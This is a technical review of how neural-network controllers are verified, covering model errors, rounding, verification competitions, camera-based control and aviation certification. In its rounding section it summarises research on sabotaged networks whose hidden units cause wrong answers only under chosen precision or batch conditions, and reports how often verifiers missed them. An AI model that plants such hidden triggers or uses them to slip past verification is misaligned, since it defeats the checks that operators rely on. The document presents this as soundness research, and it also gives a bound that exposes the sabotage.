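Digital controllers normally hold each command until the next one, so the first three tools analysed the more realistic loop. But the benchmark includes no delay between the reading and the command, and a real computer needs time to run the network. The engineer has to add a maximum delay to the model and show that the program never exceeds it.

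### Errors in the plant model

As in robust control, an engineer can allow for an inaccurate plant model by adding an unknown disturbance with a stated limit. In the earlier loop, every step halves x. If a disturbance of up to 0.1 also acts at each step, any x between −r and r moves to within 0.5r + 0.1 of zero. Repeating this calculation shrinks the range towards ±0.2 instead of zero. This result is weaker, but it holds for every plant whose next state differs from the model's by at most 0.1.

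The limit has to be realistic. ARCH-COMP's unicycle benchmark allows an error of 0.0001 in the vehicle's acceleration. If the units are metres and seconds, a road that slopes by one millimetre in 100 metres would cause an error of about that size. JuliaReach also treats the error as unknown but constant, so its proof does not strictly cover an error that changes during the run.

Engineers who fit a plant model to measurements must also estimate the limit from measurements. Even if 3,000 new readings all stay within it, violations could still occur up to about once per 1,000 readings by the calculation used for the Sendai trials, or once every 100 seconds at ten readings a second. A wider limit is safer, but it enlarges the reachable set and makes the proof harder to find.

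Frequent measurements can stop model errors from building up. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes a tool that computes reachable sets fast enough for a robot to use while it plans its movements. The plant model and the controller can both be neural networks. Shen and Chou tested the tool in simulation and on real hardware, using a quadrotor and a robot that pushes a T-shaped object. The tool puts a box around the robot's estimated state to allow for sensor errors, model errors and disturbances, then follows the learned model from every state in the box. The robot repeats this with new measurements as it moves. The guarantee still depends on the box being wide enough to cover the learned model's errors between measurements.

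### A verified car in a real hallway

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) tested verified controllers on a small racing car. Each controller was a neural network that steered the car at constant throttle using only LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. The researchers estimated the car's parameters from data and modeled its motion and, separately, what the LiDAR would read between the walls of a hallway. They left out the slip angle, the small difference between where the car points and where it moves, because most verification tools did not support the arctangent in its formula.

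They then used a tool called Verisig to check that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to go round a right-angled turn. Verisig could handle about 40 laser rays, but the scanner has 1,081. The network took only about 10% of the computing time. The rest went on the plant, especially the LiDAR model.

About 90% of the real runs were safe when all reflective surfaces were covered. LiDAR faults caused the crashes. A ray that hits a shiny surface can bounce away and give a false distance. The car crashed more often when the researchers uncovered the surfaces. They reproduced the unsafe behaviour in simulation by adding similar faults, but could not train a controller that handled them.

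The proof ruled out crashes in the modelled hallway, where every ray returns the true distance. The mistake was in the model of the sensor, so a stronger proof about the network would not have helped.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Most verifiers assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results, as conventional control programs do. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, so the result of a sum can depend on its order. Adding up 512 ones, then adding 16,777,216 and subtracting it, gives 512. Starting with 16,777,216, adding the ones one at a time and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, because each 1 is lost to rounding.

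Each unit in a network adds up a list of products. A GPU divides this work among many processors, so the order of the additions can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to show that two verifiers were unsound. Their attack works only if the network runs at a different precision from the verifier. Zombori and co-authors (2021) exploited rounding inside a verifier's optimisation software to hide harmful behaviour in a network.

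In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that even a verifier with no such flaw can be wrong about the deployed network. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added hidden units that compute sums like the one above. The result of such a sum depends on the computer's precision or order of addition, so the added units can make the network give wrong answers only under chosen conditions. One version recognised 98% of the digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another recognised 98% when a GPU processed ten images at a time and 0.1% when it processed one.

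The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations:

| What triggers the wrong answers | Configurations that missed it | Test settings that triggered it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 0 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Order of addition, harder to detect | 6 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest to detect | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 |

These networks were sabotaged, and an ordinary controller is unlikely to contain weights in the millions. A standard formula bounds the rounding error of a 32-bit sum, whatever the order of addition, at about 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the number of terms times the sum of their absolute values. For 64 products no larger than 1 in magnitude, the bound is about 0.00025. An engineer can carry such bounds through all the layers and prove that the controller meets its specification with a margin large enough to cover them.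 For the sabotaged sum, the bound is about 1,000, which would reveal the sabotage.

Szász and colleagues suggest a more exact remedy when the deployed computer always adds numbers in the same order. If the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding, its bounds hold for the deployed network. This suits a small network on a single flight processor better than a large one on a GPU.

PyRAT's developers state that rounding does not invalidate the French verifier's bounds, but in 2026 they limited this statement to analyses run on CPUs. They entered that year's neural network verification competition using a machine with a GPU, so the statement may not cover all of PyRAT's results there.

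### Networks in whole numbers

Small control computers often run quantised networks, which store weights and signals as whole-number multiples of a fixed step. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum is too large for the computer to store. Szász and colleagues therefore see whole-number arithmetic as a promising way to get proofs that hold in deployment.

But quantising a network changes it, so a proof about the original no longer applies. The heater network from the first section computes u = 0.25h₁ − 0.25h₂, which keeps the heater at full power whenever the room is at least 4 degrees too cold. If the computer rounds both weights down to a multiple of 0.1, they become 0.2 and −0.3. When the room is 10 degrees too cold, h₁ is 10 and h₂ is 6, so the heater runs at only 20% of its power. Real systems use much finer steps, but the engineer still has to verify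 the rounded network, for example by treating each rounding as an unknown error of at most one step.

The competition includes an extreme case, three traffic-sign recognition networks in which most weights are either −1 or +1. Kaulen and colleagues report that two of them keep a few real-valued parameters and recognise 95% to 96% of German signs. The third has only binary parameters and recognises 82%, though its smaller input images may explain part of the difference.

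### When the verifier is wrong

The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it.

In 2025 the organizers discovered that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so they scored the main track twice. When a counterexample had to violate the specification exactly, they counted 62 wrong answers or missing counterexamples. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, more counterexamples were valid and the count rose to 495. SobolBox, a tool that estimates a network's range of outputs from samples, accounted for 437 of the 495. Its developer describes the resulting "proofs" as unsound.

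A tolerance can also make a true property look false. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample counts against other tools only if it violates the specification without any tolerance when the organisers run it. If its output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns full points, but no tool loses any.

Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 wrong answers or missing counterexamples in the 2026 main track. A new tool called Agate produced 955 of them, and its developer reported a last-minute bug that had corrupted its counterexamples. The other 12 tools produced 180, compared with about 24,000 correct answers. Of these 180, 94 came from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum, while five tools, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, had none.

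These counts miss a false proof if no tool finds a counterexample. The competition therefore includes SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems that all have counterexamples, some of them deliberately hard to find. Any proof that a tool reports for these problems is false. The organisers plan to explore using such known answers for scoring.

Tools can also misread the specification they are meant to check. The competition's original file format for specifications had no precise definition, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and these programs differed in subtle ways. A new version with a formal grammar appeared in 2026.

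### Proofs that a small program can check

A counterexample is easy to check because anyone can run the network on it. To make a proof equally easy to check, a verifier can record its reasoning for a separate program to review. Researchers call this record a proof certificate, but it is unrelated to Lyapunov and barrier functions, which are also called certificates.

For the earlier network u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), the record could consist of the two cases from the branch-and-bound proof, one on each side of x = 0. The checker confirms that they cover the whole range and that the arithmetic in each is right.

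In larger problems, each case comes with a list of linear inequalities and a multiplier for each. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives an impossible statement, such as 0 ≥ 0.1, which shows that the case contains no counterexample. The checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, and its program can be far simpler than the verifier's. An engineer then doesn't have to trust the verifier, which matters for a tool like Vibecheck, whose code came from an AI agent. But the record can be enormous, because it needs an entry for every case the verifier considered.

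Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. In the drug-dosing proof, Rocq still had to accept Marabou's result as an axiom. Sirman and colleagues point out that better connections already exist for general-purpose logic solvers. SMTCoq, for example, replays a solver's result in Rocq with a verified checker.

They also had a problem translating the specification for Marabou, which does not accept strict inequalities. The translation replaced "less than" with "at most", which they considered unsound. They rewrote the specification to avoid this and proved in Rocq that the new version was sufficient.

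Even a perfectly checked proof about real numbers leaves the deployed computer's rounding and the plant model to be justified separately.

### The same problems in conventional control

A guarantee for a conventional controller also depends on an accurate plant model, correct timing, harmless rounding errors and a valid proof. The Gripen crashes involved actuator limits, and Rouhling found mistakes in a published stability proof for a pendulum.

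Some of these conditions are harder to check for a learned controller. The pendulum controller u = −2θ − 2ω needs two multiplications, whereas the quadrotor network in ARCH-COMP needs about 9,000, so rounding errors can enter in many more places. An engineer can read a linear loop's tolerance for delay from its phase margin, but usually has to rerun a network's verification with the delay included. The proofs are also longer. A person can check the pendulum's Lyapunov function by hand, but one of the quadrotor proofs described earlier required 2.7 billion boxes.

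The plant model is no less accurate for a network than for a conventional controller if the plant and sensors are the same. If the motor is too weak to balance a rod, the rod will fall with either kind of controller. But engineers often choose networks for tasks that are hard to model, such as steering by LiDAR or camera. The racing car's difficulties came from its LiDAR, which would have given a conventional controller the same false distances.

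## What can be proved about controllers that use cameras or very large models?

Researchers have proved that small camera-based controllers are safe, but only for the images that a mathematical stand-in for the camera can produce. They have not verified any of the very large models that now steer some robots. The closest results concern small components that check or choose the robot's final command.

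### The missing specification

A proof needs a precisely defined set of inputs. For the heater, that set was a range of temperatures. For a pedestrian detector, it would be every image that shows a pedestrian, and nobody can define that set exactly. An exact definition would be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the engineer would no longer need the network.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". These images are hard to model because they depend on the other car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road, as well as the distance. The racing car's LiDAR was easier to model because geometry determines how far a laser beam travels before it hits a wall.

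The networks are also much larger. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network with 24 layers that guides aircraft along taxiways. It takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, whereas no network in the 2026 closed-loop competition had more than 12 inputs.

### Small changes to one photograph

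The image problems in the network verification competition work around the missing specification by starting from a photograph with a known label. In Kaulen and colleagues' example, the verifier must prove local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every image in which each pixel is within a threshold ε of the original.

Local robustness is useful against slight sensor noise and some deliberate attacks, but ordinary changes in a scene are far larger than the changes it covers. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the proof allows each pixel to change by at most ε = 1. A cloud that darkens the scene by 10% lowers a pixel from 200 to 180, twenty times the permitted change. If the camera turns slightly, a pixel at the edge of a dark coat against a white wall may change by 200 levels. A person would still see the same pedestrian, but the proof covers only images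 in which every pixel is within one level of its original value.

The proof also does not cover a different pedestrian on another street. An engineer could repeat it for a million photographs and still have proved nothing about most of the images a car's camera will capture.

### A runway drawn by a network

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) wanted a proof that also covered changes in the scene. They studied a much smaller relative of TaxiNet. This network receives greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels from a camera on the wing of a Cessna. From each image, it estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline in metres and its heading error θ in degrees. The steering angle is then −0.74p − 0.44θ.

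They replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to draw images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. They trained it on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all showing the same 200 metres of runway. The generator's inputs are p, θ and two latent variables, which account for differences between images at the same p and θ, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

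Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs, which existing verifiers can handle. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used the verifier to bound the steering angle over all values of the latent variables, then used a model of the aircraft's motion to find the cells it could enter next. The analysis started from every position on the 20-metre-wide runway, with headings up to 10 degrees off. Within 16 seconds, the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centreline, which the aircraft can never leave. The analysis was inconclusive for some starting states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards. From those states, the aircraft probably leaves the runway before it can turn.

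These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. To check how well those match the simulator's images, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. Even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. But this test used the same stretch of runway, and they left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator produced strange artefacts near the ends of the wider range. That was reasonable, but it means they partly chose which images the proof would cover.

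Staying on the runway is also less demanding than Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet, which, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

### Braking by camera

Cai and colleagues applied the method to a car that must stop behind a stationary vehicle. The controller received 20 images a second. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells.

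When the analysis covered one control step at a time, it could not prove any cell safe, even with the car 60 metres away and almost standing still. Each cell is 0.6 metres long. At 0.3 m/s, the car moves only 1.5 centimetres between images, but a verifier that records only whole cells has to count the next cell as one the car may have reached. After about a hundred such steps, or five seconds, the computed set of reachable cells extends to the obstacle.

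Treating three steps as one large network reduced this error, but 39% of the cells remained undecided. Cai and colleagues then tried 10 images a second instead of 20. The controller performed slightly worse, but the share of undecided cells fell to 7% because the verifier rounded to whole cells less often.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled every cell of the original problem. More than half of their safety proofs came from working backward from the collision, as in FABRIC. They also attempted a colour version:

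| Camera model | Analysis | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

In many of the unsafe cells, no controller could keep the car safe. A car that is 10 metres from the obstacle at 30 m/s would have to brake at 45 m/s², several times what tyres can deliver. Almost all the undecided colour cells are ones the researchers had not yet analysed.

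The complete result in the second row uses the less faithful camera model. The grey GAN's images score 0.449 for structural similarity to the simulated camera's, where 1 is a perfect match. The colour world model scores 0.823 with only 29,000 parameters. Its latent variables represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a range of values corresponds to a range of conditions. But its training images also came from a simulator, and no theorem connects the model to a real camera.

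The colour result also required a simpler perception network. The benchmark's original type of network, which uses attention layers as vision transformers do, estimated distances more than twice as accurately. But in about 10 GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues could verify only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 with the simpler network. An engineer who wants a proof may therefore have to accept a controller that estimates distances less accurately.

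Researchers disagree about how much variation a camera model should include. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) use a model that draws exactly one image for each state in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. They argue that latent variables without physical meaning force the verifier to consider images that no camera would take. Their bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. A better way of splitting the starting states also reduced the undecided share in a camera version of CartPole from 22% to 8%.

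Akinwande and colleagues object that a model with one image per state leaves out the variation that makes cameras hard to verify. This objection seems decisive for roads, where the same spot looks different at noon and at dusk. Such a model would better suit a factory cell with constant lighting.

### Perception as a table of errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues studied the full-size TaxiNet without modelling the camera or the network's layers. They ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its mistakes. The aircraft was heading roughly straight in 7,035 of these images. The network classified 67.5% of them correctly, but classified 30.4% as heading left and 2.1% as heading right.

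These percentages replace the camera and the network in the closed loop. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random with the measured probabilities, applies the controller's rule and moves the aircraft. A program called PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns by more than 35 degrees. For 30 steps, this takes less than a tenth of a second. The size of the network does not matter, because the calculation uses only its error rates.

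Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples from a distribution that never changes. They also treat errors at successive steps as independent, which is often unrealistic. For example, their system checks the network's internal values for each image, and 82.1% of the images pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it gives up after a set number of failures. With three attempts, the chance of giving up would be 0.179³, or about 0.6%, if failures were independent. But a picture taken a moment later shows almost the same scene, so glare that spoils the first will probably spoil the next two, and the true chance could be close to 18%.

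Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that lighting matters just as much. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network judged the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability of straying too far within 40 steps, for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting straight on the centreline:

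| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3% |
| Bright, then dark | 32% |
| Dark throughout | 55% |
| All images pooled | 31% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for conditions that change in an unknown order. If the risk in each stretch is at most ε, and the aircraft ends each stretch in a state where this limit still applies, the total risk over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With a 3% risk per stretch, the total over ten stretches is at most about 26%. The engineer must still foresee every condition and collect images of it, so a calculation based on dry taxiways does not cover snow.

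### Guarantees that hold nine times out of ten

Conformal prediction turns measurements into a guarantee without any model of the network. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it to find how much a slight camera shift can change a simulated robot arm's commands. They measure the changes because passing sets of images through the large visual network would be slow and give very loose bounds.

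Suppose an engineer does 99 runs, each with a new starting situation and a random camera shift, and records the largest change in any command during each run. Let q be the 90th smallest of these values. If the next run comes from the same source, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than q. In general, for n runs and a permitted failure rate of α, q is the kth smallest value, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

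The argument requires the old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Successive images from one run are not exchangeable, since each resembles the one before, so Huang and colleagues counted a whole run as one observation. They also used set-based training on the small network that turns visual features into commands, which reduced q without making the arm less capable at its tasks.

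The 90% is an average over all situations, so the failures could all occur in one kind of scene. The guarantee also covers changes in commands, not collisions. Huang and colleagues compare the commands at the same states, without following where the first altered command would take the arm. Like testing, conformal prediction needs many runs to give a guarantee about rare failures. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most α takes at least 1/α − 1 runs, which is 999,999 runs for a rate of one in a million.

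Exchangeability fails when conditions change. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) warn in *When Environments Shift* that the guarantees no longer hold once the deployment environment differs from the one that supplied the data. For TaxiNet, a 90% guarantee derived from bright images would not hold in the dark.

A controller that keeps learning changes the data it receives. If a car learns to brake later, it will see obstacles from closer range than it did in the calibration runs. One remedy is to give more weight to old runs that resemble the new behaviour, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the quantities this requires as hard to calculate for high-dimensional data.

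Another remedy is to allow for a limited change in advance. In the simplest version, if an update cannot change the probability of any event by more than 5 percentage points, calibrating for 95% still guarantees 90%. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) calculates such an allowance from the closed loop's sensitivity to changes in the controller, so its safety and stability guarantees carry over from one round of learning to the next. This works for changes the controller causes, but nobody can calculate a similar limit for unexpected outside changes, such as snowfall.

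### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words, and produces a robot's movements. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) explain in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that earlier systems used language models only as planners, to break an instruction into steps the robot could already perform. They add that none of these models has a formal guarantee, so the evidence for their safety comes only from tests.

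A count of completed tasks is weak evidence of safety. A 95% success rate, for example, means one failure in 20 attempts, and a dropped part counts the same as a blow to a worker.

Corsi and colleagues consider vision-language-action models far beyond what existing verifiers can handle. Their system, FEARL, therefore uses a small network, with two layers of 32 units, to choose the action. This network receives a short list of numbers between −1 and 1 from the large model, along with readings from separate safety sensors, such as 11 laser distances.

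The verifier looks for sensor readings at which the small network never chooses an unsafe action, whatever numbers the large model sends. At those readings, the guarantee holds even if the large model misreads the scene or hallucinates an object. At other readings, a shield checks each action while the robot is running and replaces it if necessary.

With this arrangement, the robots committed no safety violations in three simulated environments, one of which also used an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model. The indoor controller also worked on a real wheeled robot without retraining. However, the verification is partly statistical. It guarantees, with high probability, that at most a small fraction of the certified region is unsafe, so the shield may stay inactive for some unsafe inputs.

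Corsi and colleagues can specify safety because their rule, "do not drive into something close by," is a statement about distances, which the robot measures with 11 laser beams. Those measurements cannot help a robot obey "do not put the bleach next to the food," which is not a statement about distances.

Other researchers put a barrier-function filter after the large model. *VLSA* (2025) presents one called AEGIS and names two difficulties. The filter needs exact positions but the robot has images, and someone or something must decide which objects are hazards for the task. If a vision network supplies the positions, the filter's guarantee depends on that network being right.

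*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes RoboGuard, a system in which a language model translates safety rules from everyday language into temporal logic. The resulting specification is precise, but it may not match what the person meant, and a monitor can enforce only the specification.

### Waymo's safety record

Companies that put large learned systems on public roads rely mainly on experience. Waymo's driverless taxis, which use cameras, LiDAR and radar, have the longest record. Waymo has published comparisons in which its cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

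Unlike the TaxiNet proofs, this evidence comes from real streets, cameras and weather. A large difference over many millions of miles is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison is easier to question, because Waymo carried it out and had to decide which human drivers were comparable. The record is also less informative about rarer events. If something never happened in 300 million miles, we could conclude from the formula used for the Sendai subway only that it happens less than about once in 100 million miles.

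On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

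The driving record also covers only past software and roads. Waymo has issued several software recalls since 2024. An update that corrects the cars' behaviour in one situation may change it in others, so miles driven before the update are weaker evidence about the new version.

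## What evidence do certifying authorities accept?

Aviation authorities approve conventional software based on traceable requirements and thorough tests, and they accept formal proof in place of some tests. They are starting with neural networks that no longer learn and whose failure would do limited harm. Engineers can use formal verification to support an application for approval, but no authority requires it.

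### How airborne software gets approved

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C. Both the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept it. Engineers assign the software a design assurance level (DAL) according to the worst effect a failure could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
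|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition must be shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No requirement |

Tests cannot demonstrate the strictest aviation target of one failure per billion hours, so DO-178C regulates how engineers develop and check the software. They break each requirement down until a programmer can implement it directly, then link it to the code and to tests. At levels A to C, they also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Code that no test runs may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function.

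For example, suppose a programmer accidentally leaves an instruction in a heater program that switches the heater off when the room is between 5.25 and 5.75 degrees too cold. Tests at −1 and 10 degrees both pass, but neither runs that instruction. The coverage report shows this, and the engineer finds no requirement for the instruction and deletes it.

The 2011 supplement DO-333 allows formal proof as evidence. Airbus, for example, used proofs about individual functions in place of tests. The proof method must be sound, and the engineers must justify its assumptions.

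### Two tests that cover a whole network

The faulty heater network from the first section has the same defect, since it switches the heater off at 5.5 degrees, but coverage would not reveal it. A test at 10 degrees makes all five ReLUs active, and a test at −1 makes them all inactive. Together, the two tests run every line and take every decision both ways. Each decision has only one condition, so the tests satisfy even the coverage rule for level A. The network gives the right answer in both tests, so the engineer would see no failed test and no unused line.

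Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give 100% coverage of a network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

Tracing requirements into the code is no more useful. In the original heater network, a person chose the number 4 because the heater must reach full power at 4 degrees. In a trained network, an algorithm sets the weights to fit the training data, so Cofer (2023) calls the traceability objectives irrelevant for networks in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. An engineer can trace the weights only to the training data and procedure, and must then show that the data represent every situation the requirements cover.

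### Rules in preparation

EASA uses an approach called "learning assurance", which extends the conventional process to the data and the training. The engineer must show that the data suit the intended use, test the network on independent data and put a limit on how much worse it may perform on new inputs. The engineer must also show that converting the network for the aircraft's computer does not degrade it. If that computer changes later, the approval does not automatically carry over, which is sensible because rounding and the order of addition can change a network's output.

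EASA has developed these ideas in a series of concept papers that serve as guidance. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers networks that assist people or work with them. A proposed third issue, released in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human present (EASA, 2026).

EASA published its first proposed regulation on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

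The proposal also responds to the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on high-risk AI, including many safety components. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The Act applies to aircraft indirectly. EASA cites Article 108, which provides for the Act's requirements to enter aviation law through aviation's own rules.

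SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards organisations, are writing a common standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. An early ballot produced about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gave the end of the year. The first issue covers only level C and below. "ARP" stands for "aerospace recommended practice", so even after publication a company could propose another way to satisfy the authorities.

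The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. Its 2024 roadmap sets out principles, such as starting with less critical functions, but no detailed certification rules. The FAA and each applicant agree on the necessary evidence in a document called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the joint standard's emphasis on the development process. It would rather evaluate the network that flies, including its expected error and its sensitivity (how much a change in the input changes the output).

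For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024. In its slides, the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs quotes the document as saying that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Each manufacturer instead has to build a safety argument for its own project.

### Learning in flight

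The aviation authorities want the network to stop learning before it enters service. EASA will initially accept only offline supervised learning, and the first issue of the joint standard has the same restriction. The FAA will begin with "learned" AI, which stays fixed, rather than "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's concern that continued learning may weaken a system's original safety profile. Britain's military regulator, MAA (2025), also recommends fixed models for early uses.

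SAE International and EUROCAE plan to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue. A network can finish its trial and error in a simulator, so this would not necessarily allow learning in flight. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the safety argument to the manufacturer. If a car keeps learning on the road, that argument would have to cover every version its network could become.

Most network verifiers need fixed weights too. But this requirement excludes the adaptive networks of Lewis and his co-authors, whose stability proof depends on continued learning. NASA's F-15 network, which learned in flight, would not qualify for these first approvals either.

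### Proof as one option

Formal verification can fill part of the gap that structural coverage leaves, because a verifier searches for unintended behaviour directly. Cofer describes a test in which the verifier Marabou checked a Boeing collision-avoidance network. When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned its aircraft away. But it did not always turn away when the other aircraft was approaching at the minimum distance in the specification.

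EASA is exploring formal methods as a way to meet its objectives, but it also considers runtime monitors and automatically generated tests. Cofer, of the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, lists formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning and extremely dense testing as ways to justify the absence of unintended behaviour. Bound propagation suits the FAA's interest in sensitivity because it can give a guaranteed limit, whereas tests give only examples. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a manufacturer could include a proof in its safety argument, but the quoted passage gives no detailed criteria for judging whether the argument is sufficient.

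### A network that predicts bearing wear

A joint study by EASA and Collins, completed in April 2023, shows what a proof could contribute to an application for certification. It examined a network that estimates the remaining life of a bearing in an aircraft's equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so the network does not control the aircraft.

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe the method. The network reads condition indicators, which are measurements that reflect wear, over a period of time. Collins also contributed three versions of the network to the annual verification competition, where Ladner and colleagues list three kinds of property:

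- **Robustness:** errors in some readings must not change the estimate too much. Between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate must move in the right direction when readings shift steadily, here by 5% to 20%.
- **If-then properties:** inputs within certain ranges must produce an estimate within an expected range.

Suppose a much simpler estimator predicts 500 − 100v hours of remaining life from one vibration reading, v. At v = 2 it predicts 300 hours. A 10% error in the reading changes the prediction to between 280 and 320 hours, and stronger vibration always lowers it. A network that predicted 300 hours for every bearing would be perfectly robust, and its estimate would never rise with vibration. An if-then property could reject this network, however, for example by requiring a prediction below 100 hours whenever v is above 4.

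Kirov and colleagues wanted properties such as robustness to hold for all inputs, but they checked them only around the points in the test dataset so that existing verifiers could handle the problem. They combined abstract interpretation, which over-approximates the network's outputs, with simulations that search for counterexamples.

Like the proofs about single photographs, these local proofs leave gaps. If a network has 16 inputs and each proof covers a fifth of every input's range, a million proofs cover less than a thousandth of a percent of all combinations. Real bearings produce only some of these combinations, so a good test dataset covers a larger share of the cases that matter. However, Kirov and colleagues did not calculate how well the local checks represent the global property, which they left to future work.

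*IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA's summary of the joint study, concludes that formal methods can help to meet several key certification objectives, but states that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks. Collins had an interest in a favourable result, since the project goals listed in Cofer's slides include having EASA validate formal methods as a means of compliance, which would make Collins a technology leader in the area. The study was research and did not lead to approval of the network.

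### What the authorities have approved

The clearest success is a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper that explains how such evidence can demonstrate compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not list a formal proof among the evidence.

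The pilot makes the final decision, so the function is at level D. DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage or tracing into the code at that level, and Cofer describes level D software as a black box that engineers test against its requirements. The FAA therefore did not have to solve the problems that networks pose at higher levels. Its agreement covers only the evidence for a network that advises the pilot, not for one that flies the aircraft.

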